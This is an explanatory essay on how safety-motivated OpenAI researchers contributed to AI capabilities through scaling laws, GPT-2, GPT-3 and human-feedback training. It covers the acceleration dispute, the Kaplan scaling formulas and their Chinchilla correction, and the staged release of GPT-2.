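# How safety-motivated researchers advanced AI capabilities through scaling laws and human feedback

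## The dispute and the people in it

Between 2016 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, did much of the early work behind today's chatbots. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. They built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train a model on people's judgements of its output, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT.

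Many of these researchers had gone into AI because they feared that advanced systems could cause large-scale harm, even human extinction. Several did the work as members of OpenAI's safety team. Other people with the same fear now argue that the work brought the danger closer. The dispute is therefore mostly among safety-motivated people, meaning those who give reducing large-scale harm from advanced AI as a main reason for their work, whatever its effect.

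### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model goes through a very large collection of text and predicts, at each point, what comes next. The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of facts, but a model has to pick up some chemistry to predict chemistry textbooks well.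 Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe large-scale pretraining as a technique for creating capable, general-purpose models. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, is a major cost for large models.

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training that makes the model behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or choose good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

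Most of the argument depends on two more terms, capabilities and alignment. Capabilities are what a system can do, and alignment is getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend. A model that has learned the correct dose of a drug but repeats a popular myth when a patient asks has the capability but lacks the alignment. In *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides from inside the laboratory, Irving (2019) made a similar distinction between capabilities work, which improves "our ability to do things with ML" (machine learning), and safety work, which aims at systems that "reliably do what humans want".

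Alignment and capabilities work are much harder to separate in practice. A model that does what people ask is a better product, so progress on alignment can make it easier to sell. A team testing whether a model will follow complicated human wishes also needs a model that can handle complicated language. Irving's slides listed "natural language" under capabilities while Irving's own safety team was fine-tuning language models.

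### The safety researchers at OpenAI

Dario Amodei trained as a biophysicist, worked on speech recognition at Baidu and then on AI at Google, and joined OpenAI in mid-2016. In a 2017 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he had come for the talented researchers and for a good environment for thinking about safety alongside ongoing AI research (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). OpenAI was then a nonprofit of about 55 people. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks.

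Amodei saw no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) could not destroy humanity. But he rejected the view, which he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this was the likely outcome. He thought it perhaps more than 50% likely that the way to make such a system safe would become clear as it came nearer, and compared safety research to installing a fire alarm. He also told Wiblin that his work was not meant to slow AI down, and that if anything "maybe it accelerates progress a little bit although that's probably a minor ...". So he had already considered the possibility of acceleration, and thought it did not matter much, before GPT-2 and the scaling laws.

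Two beliefs that Amodei described in 2017 explain much of what followed. One was the general view at OpenAI that working on AI safety requires being at the forefront of AI. The other was his own preference for safety problems that researchers could test on existing systems. He had set out that approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and others. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) recorded a stronger version of it, that the research most valuable for safety also has substantial value for solving today's problems. Researchers who choose projects this way will tend to invent things that companies want.

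Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible route to alignment was to train a model toward behavior that people rate highly. He expected this simple version to fail eventually, but he wanted to build it anyway because most researchers dismissed the whole approach as impractical and nobody could work on the fixes until a basic version existed. He led the first RLHF paper in 2017 and left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory.

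Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, convinced that language models were the most important place to try this. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls leading OpenAI's Reflection Team, whose task was to learn what people want by asking them questions. Irving ultimately wanted to develop debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, and human feedback was the first step toward it. After moving to Google DeepMind, Irving said in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that the plan hadn't changed and the work was still building up to it. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper while at DeepMind and took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, so he had a part in the early history of RLHF but not in that of GPT-2 or GPT-3.

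These people disagreed about the danger itself. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had sketched his disagreement with Amodei on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving expected a shift somewhere between human-level and superhuman systems, with no data from beyond it.

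The scaling research was also part of the safety team's work. Irving's slides list a subteam named Foresight, whose question was "How do neural networks scale?" and whose purpose was to help know if and when AGI might happen. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor and an old friend of Amodei's, led the scaling-law work as a part-time employee. Sam McCandlish, another physicist, was on the safety team and built a group to study scaling, according to *Sam McCandlish*, a short profile on The Org, a site that publishes organisation charts. His position on that team is better evidence of his motives than any stated motive. Kaplan gave his reasons in a filmed conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the company that part of the group later started. He joked that he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends, then said more seriously that he had become convinced AI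 was on a very steep path and wanted to help it go well.

The same conversation has the fullest account of how others became involved. Tom Brown, later first author on the GPT-3 paper, had a background in start-ups and asked advisers in 2016 how he could help with AI safety without being great at mathematics. Some told him he would need to be superb at decision theory, and others doubted that anything dramatic was coming. People at OpenAI told him that engineering would help. Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, had sat at the desk next to Amodei's at Google. Jack Clark left a reporting job at Bloomberg in 2016 and later ran OpenAI's policy work. Clark's story is about realising how big AI would be, and catastrophe features less in it than in Brown's.

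These are all recollections by people whose company markets itself on safety, which makes them somewhat weaker evidence. The 2017 interview and the 2019 slides don't have that problem, and they are consistent with the recollections. The safety motive seems to have been real, at least for Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Brown, though it may not have been anyone's only motive.

### Colleagues with other reasons

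Several people essential to GPT-3 do not fit the description of safety-motivated researchers, or fit it only partly. Alec Radford built the first GPT model, gathered the larger dataset for the second, and co-led the later work with Amodei. He did not present it as safety research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had long believed that bigger networks would do better, and he officially directed the scaling of its language models. He later turned to safety and founded Safe Superintelligence, but that does not show what motivated him in 2019. According to the journalist Karen Hao, OpenAI's executives, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the push for scale out of ambition and a desire for publicity.

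Schulman is the hardest to classify. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but the podcast Manifold introduced him as co-lead of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team and a designer of better learning algorithms. Counting him as safety-motivated increases the share of RLHF credited to that group.

Around the start of 2021 Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Olah and Clark left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. The usual explanation is that OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough for them. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises reporting by Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, who found plenty of support for that explanation, along with personal slights and a struggle for power.

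### The charge and the defence

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, published the strongest version of the charge in September 2025. It concerns eight OpenAI colleagues who later founded, led or advised Anthropic, especially Amodei. Ellen argues that they "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists". They published RLHF, which made language models fit to sell. Amodei pressed for making GPT-3 as large as the available chips allowed, while colleagues wanted to go more gradually. Then the group published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, which showed competitors which direction to pursue. Ellen holds that the scaling of GPT by itself shortened timelines (the time left until AI reaches some very high level of ability) so much that nothing the group did afterwards could make up for it. In Ellen's view, they should have refused to go further after the first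 GPT and looked for allies to stop others.

Ellen warns that the essay is "not a balanced analysis" and that it overstates how much of GPT was the work of safety people, and names Sutskever, Radford and Altman as others responsible. More importantly for the argument, Ellen also admits to believing that nobody can keep an AGI under control for long enough to be safe, and so gives the technical safety research little or no weight. If that belief is right, any speed-up would be a net loss and the argument hardly needs the history, but readers who reject it have to ask what the research was worth.

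The complaint also appears outside that essay. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the mistakes that people in the field attributed to the movement included support for the leading AGI companies and the race that resulted. The sample was small and not necessarily representative.

Defenders reply that the speed-up was small and that others would soon have found the same methods. Some add that a slower start would have created an overhang, a stock of unused hardware or unnoticed ability that someone could later exploit all at once. They also argue that researchers need capable models to learn how such models fail. The same reasoning underlies the aim in Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* to "differentially accelerate" safety work, meaning to speed it up relative to everything else.

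### Four questions that people run together

There is least disagreement about what these people contributed, because they claim the credit themselves. Amodei's website describes him as a co-inventor of RLHF who led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD* credits Kaplan's scaling-law research with having "revolutionized the AI industry". The Amodei siblings presented their new company in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, where they named GPT-3 and scaling laws among the things the team was known for.

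Someone can contribute a lot to a technology without making it arrive much earlier. If Radford and Sutskever would have scaled up GPT without Amodei, or if Google would have done it a year later, then the counterfactual acceleration (how much earlier something happened than it would have without a given person or group) is smaller than the credit suggests. The two sides often estimate it for different people or groups and for different outcomes, so their figures could differ widely and both be true. For example, Christiano guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, while Ellen guesses that the existence of OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

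The size of the speed-up does not settle how much harm it did, or whether it did any. Most critics assume that each month of delay would have given safety research and governments another month to prepare. Proponents of the overhang argument dispute this, at least in part, because they think early progress made later progress less abrupt. If they are right, a bigger acceleration could even count in the researchers' favour.

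The counterfactual test has to apply as strictly to what safety gained as it does to capabilities. A defender who says that somebody else would soon have invented RLHF cannot also claim as a benefit all the safety research that RLHF made possible, since most of that research would also have come soon anyway. Critics must also accept that if nobody else would have done the group's work for years, the safety research that depended on it would have been delayed just as long.

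## Scaling laws and why a safety team studied them

In January 2020, the scaling group on OpenAI's safety team published its main result, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). It found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its developers add parameters, data or compute, and that fairly cheap training runs are enough to draw the curve. The group wanted forecasts like this partly so that people would take the risks of AI seriously. But anyone with enough money to train a larger model could use the same curve to estimate how much better it would perform.

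### What the group measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and nearly every later language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The collection held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and predicts). Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2, and the training data ranged from 22 million tokens to the whole collection. For each model they recorded the loss, which is the average penalty for its predictions on text kept out of training.

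The shape of the network mattered very little. A wide 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Scale mattered much more, and the effect of each of its three ingredients fitted a power law, a formula in which each doubling of the input multiplies the output by the same factor.

| What limits the model | Fitted formula for the loss L | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
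| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Training data in tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days, C | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a million billion operations per second for a day. Each formula holds only when the other factors are plentiful. The formula for parameters, for example, assumes that the model has as much text and training as it can use.

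The percentages come from the exponents. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which is a 16% reduction. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. Because the loss is logarithmic, a loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 1.93 means about 14%.

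These are poor returns by most standards. Halving the loss by increasing model size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, and doing so by increasing compute would take about a million times as much. The result was exciting because Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves bending at the upper end. They knew the curves had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

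### How to spend a compute budget

The cost of a training run follows from a short calculation. When one token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, and for D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports 3.14 × 10²³.

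A fixed compute budget therefore fixes the product of N and D, so a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. To find the best balance, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss with two terms. The first is the loss a model of a given size would reach after unlimited training, which falls with size at an exponent of about 0.077. The second is the extra loss from stopping early, which falls with the number of training steps at an exponent of 0.76. Because the second exponent is ten times the first, the extra loss from short training shrinks quickly as training continues, while the loss from a small model shrinks very slowly as the model grows. The total loss is lowest when training stops at about 10% above the loss the model would eventually reach, and the saved compute is used for a larger model.

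Kaplan and colleagues fitted the best model size as growing with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the amount of data as C^0.27. By these fits, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Most researchers at the time trained models almost until they stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their recipe would reach the same loss with 65% less compute, using a model 2.7 times larger.

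The number of training steps barely grew with compute, as C^0.03, so a run with a hundred times the compute would need only about 15% more sequential steps. Nearly all the extra text could go into larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel. This was probably as useful as the advice on model size to a laboratory that could buy chips but could not wait years for a result.

### What the formulas told a laboratory

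Suppose a laboratory has trained models with up to 10 petaflop/s-days of compute and is deciding whether to pay for 1,000. The formulas predict a 21% lower loss from a model 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much text. The laboratory can check the trend on its own small models before paying for the larger run. Once that run starts, it can estimate the final loss from the early results.

The formulas did not predict what the new model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why any of the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

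OpenAI trusted the scaling laws enough to keep training larger models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues cited the smooth trend in loss as a reason to think that a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples might also grow with scale. They trained GPT-3 to test this, and found that the trend in loss continued for about two more orders of magnitude of compute.

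Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws contradicted each other at large scales, a caveat that looks more important now than it did then. The compute law predicted that loss would fall as C^−0.050, where C is compute, but they recommended increasing the data so slowly that the data law would allow a fall of only about C^−0.03. The two predictions crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one law had to fail by then. GPT-3 used about 3,600. They speculated that the crossing might mark the point where a model had extracted everything there was to learn from text. It more likely resulted from a mistake in their advice about data, which was not discovered for two years.

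### Where the idea came from

Amodei had been looking at curves like these since 2014. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he described his first job in AI, at Baidu, where his task was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He added layers, trained for longer and used more data, and saw "very consistent patterns". He at first assumed they were peculiar to speech, but then he saw them in game-playing and robotics, and Sutskever told him that models in general "just want to learn".

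He wrote this view down in an internal document he named "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in 2026, clever techniques matter very little and about seven things matter a lot. They are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. Amodei dates the document to 2017 but also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in mid-2018. Either way, it predates the formulas by more than a year. He recalls putting the odds that the hypothesis was right at about 50% in 2019, when he first saw the scaling in language models.

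Other researchers had published parts of the quantitative result. Studies from 2001 had found power laws linking performance to the amount of data. In 2017, after Amodei had left Baidu, Joel Hestness and colleagues there reported that performance in tasks such as machine translation and speech recognition improved smoothly and predictably with scale. In 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted one formula for error as a function of both model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu work perhaps the closest to their own, and acknowledged that Rosenfeld's group had fitted a similar formula.

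In OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing exponentially since 2012, doubling every few months. Ganguli and colleagues later estimated that it had grown more than 300,000-fold over about a decade. Researchers could forecast very little from this trend without also knowing how compute affected performance, which the 2020 paper measured for language models.

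Earlier studies had already found power laws, and the 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues was new mainly in the range it covered and how it used the results. They followed the trends in language modelling over more than seven orders of magnitude, treated compute as a budget, and used the fits to work out how large a model to build and when to stop training it. The earlier studies make it harder to argue that nobody else would have found the basic regularity, but they are weaker evidence about who would have turned it into practical guidance, or when.

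The safety-motivated researchers had help with this work. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and Amodei guided it, but Radford helped build the training code and the datasets.

### The 2022 correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that the recipe was wrong about data. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

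They described the loss with a formula that is simpler than Kaplan's:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. If α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of data to parameters is nearly the same at every compute budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. With both exponents at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is (B/A)^(1/0.35), or about 20 tokens per parameter.

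If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For GPT-3's compute (C) of 3.14 × 10²³ operations, this gives about 51 billion parameters (N) and about a trillion tokens (D). OpenAI had instead trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens for each parameter. By the estimates of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model as large as GPT-3 was the best choice only with about 12 times GPT-3's compute.

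OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than its own formula implied. With the constants that Kaplan and colleagues published, the formula gives between 300 and 500 billion parameters for the compute used to train GPT-3, depending on how one adjusts for batch size. So the scaling law can't be the only thing that determined GPT-3's size.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much data. On a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also needed much less compute to run. The new rule mostly removes the contradiction that had puzzled Kaplan's group, too. If data grows as C^0.5, the group's data law allows the loss to fall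 as C^−0.0475, which nearly matches their compute law.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment that the training program makes at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they should have. The explanation was plausible, but later experiments did not support it.

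Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's unadjusted result, in which the best size grew with compute at an exponent of about 0.85, and then removed one suspected cause at a time:

- Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's group had left out, brought the exponent down to about 0.70.
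- Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from zero, brought it to 0.60. The original warm-up was so long that small models passed their ideal stopping point before it had finished.
- Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, as Hoffmann's group had suggested, moved it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size and other training settings separately for each model size brought it to between 0.50 and 0.52, even with no decay in the learning rate at all.

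Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculated what Kaplan's group would have seen if Chinchilla's formula were true. Kaplan's group left embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, out of its parameter count. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be more than half of a very small model's. For small models with embeddings excluded, Chinchilla's formula produces an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's published 0.73.

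The two accounts weigh the causes differently, but both trace the error to small models. Details that hardly matter in a large network distorted the results for small ones, and the group extrapolated the distortion upward by several orders of magnitude. The forecast that loss would keep falling still held, but the instructions for reaching a lower loss with the least compute were wrong.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the compute wasted through this mistake as the ratio of the compute a developer used to the compute that Chinchilla's rule would need for the same loss. For GPT-3 the ratio is about 1.6 or 2.4, depending on which of two published sets of constants one uses, so OpenAI could have reached the same loss with roughly 40 to 60% less compute. That much compute was worth a lot of money, but it was small compared with the growth in compute over the same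 years, so the mistake probably did not delay anyone for long.

The rule of twenty tokens per parameter does not hold in every case. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which better data lowered the best ratio. The rule also accounts only for the compute used in training. A company that expects millions of people to use a model will often prefer to train a smaller one for far longer, because each answer then costs less. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter.

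### A forecast that people could act on

In the filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, Olah said that the scaling work took place within the safety team because "forecasting AI trends was important to be able to have us taken seriously", and to have safety taken seriously as a problem. Amodei agreed and gave a second reason, that existing models were not smart enough for the human-feedback training the team wanted to try.

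The first reason makes more sense given how AI researchers thought at the time. A founder who had come from physics recalled that many of them seemed scarred by the field's earlier disappointments and treated ambitious predictions as off limits. Anyone who thought AI would stay weak had no reason to worry about controlling it. A straight line through dozens of measurements was much harder to dismiss than speculation about superhuman machines.

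The paper contains almost no trace of this purpose, and its main text never discusses safety. The acknowledgements thank Christiano, Olah, Clark and Ajeya Cotra, who was then working on a long forecast of AI timelines at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The discussion section ends instead with practical advice for people building models. It suggests that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommends more research on splitting large networks across many chips.

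Critics object that publishing such a forecast helps make it come true. A scaling law predicts what will happen if somebody spends the money, and the people most likely to read it closely are those deciding whether to spend it. Ellen's charge that the group showed competitors which direction to pursue is a version of this objection.

Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Tom Henighan worked on both the scaling paper and the 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. In the later paper, they argued that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. Most research funders commit an open-ended amount of money for an uncertain result, but with a scaling law, a manager can calculate how much it will cost to reach a given loss and compare that with what it is worth. They thought that this predictability was driving the rapid development of large models, and that many institutions had started building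 them in response to it. They also named scientific curiosity and prestige as motives, but their argument comes very close to conceding the critics' causal claim.

The mistake in the recipe provides some independent evidence, because it worked as a kind of dye in the water. These are the figures that Hoffmann and colleagues give for several large models:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
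|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Before Chinchilla, OpenAI's rivals made their models larger but left the amount of training text almost unchanged. They probably did not all make this inefficient choice independently. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute it to Kaplan's paper together with GPT-3's training set-up. It is difficult to say how much Kaplan's formulas influenced companies on their own, because a working model is more persuasive than a graph, and a company could have copied GPT-3 without reading about power laws.

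The need to warn people is a fair defence of publishing the trend, since they had to see that the loss kept falling to be convinced. It is a much weaker defence of publishing the advice on how to divide a budget between parameters and data, which was of little use to anyone who did not plan to train a large model. The group could have published the trend without the advice, but nothing in the founders' conversation suggests that they considered it.

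The forecast was also more useful to investors than to people worried about danger. Scaling laws predict the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, and that can be enough for an investor who expects to sell a general-purpose model. Someone worried about safety needs to know when a particular ability will appear, which the laws don't predict. Ganguli and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example. GPT-3-type models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got it right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8%, and the full model 80%. No one could have predicted that jump from the loss curve, and a harmful ability could appear just as suddenly.

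The timing also raises a problem for the forecasting rationale. By Ganguli's account, a wave of models on GPT-3's scale appeared in 2021, about a year after GPT-3. One of Anthropic's founders thought that the field was reluctant to believe in powerful AI until about 2022. That recollection is loose, and the forecasts may have changed some minds earlier. But if it is roughly right, companies that wanted to build large models acted on the evidence before many of the sceptics the safety team had hoped to persuade.

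## How GPT-2 and GPT-3 were scaled up and released

GPT-3 itself probably persuaded those companies more than any graph did. OpenAI built up to it over two years, and the safety researchers played a larger part in each new model.

None of them was an author of the first. Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues pretrained GPT-1, which had about 100 million parameters, and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. The announcement, OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), came out on 11 June 2018, with better results than purpose-built systems on 9 of 12 language benchmarks. It got very little attention. The later releases followed in this order:

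| Date | What OpenAI made available | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 paper and the smallest version of the model | 124 million (of 1.5 billion) |
| May 2019 | Second version of GPT-2 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | Third version of GPT-2 | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper, without the model | 175 billion |
| 11 June 2020 | Access to GPT-3 models through a commercial interface | up to 175 billion |

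### A model that people could give feedback on

By the time GPT-1 appeared, Amodei's safety researchers had already used human feedback to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. They wanted to try the method on something closer to human values, and language was the obvious choice. In 2019, Amodei told Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI* (2025), that he wanted a language model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation" about what people value. GPT-1 was far too weak for that, so Radford collected a larger and more varied dataset, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models on it.

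In the founders' conversation that Anthropic filmed years later, Amodei called this need for smarter models "the whole reason" for scaling them up. Another founder recalled a related hope that a language model would have to absorb a lot of what people leave unsaid. At the time, people imagined that a powerful AI might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with humans.

Amodei gave the same reason in the 2019 interview, before GPT-3 existed and before he had a company to defend, so the later account is more than a convenient memory. The GPT-3 paper is also consistent with it. Brown and colleagues listed learning an objective from humans among the promising next steps, but they argued for it on grounds of performance. They expected pure text prediction to run into limits, and thought a useful virtual assistant would need other kinds of training as well. The experiment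 the safety team wanted was therefore also a sensible next step for anyone building a product.

"The whole reason" is also too strong for GPT-3. The wish to test human feedback explains why the team wanted a model that could follow a conversation, but not why the model had to be more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 or why OpenAI had to make that increase in one step.

### Nine months of withholding GPT-2

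GPT-2 used nearly the same design as GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Its training text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Clark, Miles Brundage and Sutskever reported in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model could write a page or more of coherent text, given a few tries. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. It scored 63% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, against a previous record of 59%.

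OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. MIT Technology Review noted that the released version was only 8% of the full size. OpenAI's announcement covered misuse by people but not loss of control over the system itself, the danger that had brought many of the safety researchers to OpenAI.

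OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of the restriction, acknowledging that some other researchers could reproduce the results. The delay was meant to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI also conceded that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing down AI as a whole, which is close to what critics later said it should have tried to do. The same announcement invited readers who were excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs.

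In May OpenAI replaced the one-off restriction with a "staged release", in which larger versions would follow after time for study. Outside partners examined the bigger models. By August, according to OpenAI, Cornell researchers had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Automatic detectors reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but a usable one would need at least 99.9%.

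The same update showed that others were catching up quickly. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. Wired's *OpenAI’s Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020) reports that two recent master's graduates also recreated the model. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release to 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and accepted that a motivated group could build such a model without its help.

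The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model had few drawbacks and may have helped prevent misuse. Hugging Face, which develops language software, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar approaches. The delay was much less effective at keeping OpenAI ahead, because OpenAI had published the model's size, training objective and data source, and a competent team needed little else to build a similar model. Everyone at OpenAI could have known this by August 2019, well before the GPT-3 paper.

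### The demonstration for Bill Gates

GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money. In early 2018, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, according to emails that came out at a later trial and were reported by TechCentral.ie. OpenAI then set up a for-profit subsidiary to take investment.

According to Hao, Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, were in favour of investing by the spring of 2019, and Bill Gates was the one holdout. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 had not excited him, and he saw no use for OpenAI's robotic hand. He wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions about them. In April a small group of researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that could do basic summarising and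 more or less answer questions. Gates was still not enthusiastic, but he dropped enough of his opposition for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year.

Some critics conclude that OpenAI could not have built GPT-3 without Microsoft's money, which it would not have received without GPT-2. Nadella's recollection partly supports this. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that Gates had warned him he would "burn this billion dollars". But Nadella also said it had not been hard to convince people that the area was important.

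Microsoft had another motive. In mid-June, two months after the demonstration, Scott sent Nadella and Gates an email with the subject line "Thoughts on OpenAI". Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes Scott's alarm at competitors' progress. Ars Technica's *Email reveals Microsoft's rushed decision to invest in OpenAI* (2024) attributes his alarm to Google's lead, which he feared Microsoft might never close on its own. The demonstration seems to have removed an obstacle, but it's much less clear that it created the wish to invest. Microsoft was so worried about Google that it might have invested in OpenAI without the demonstration.

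### The case for a head start

OpenAI had warned the public about the dangers of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models would presumably be more dangerous. Hao reports that Amodei nevertheless argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed.

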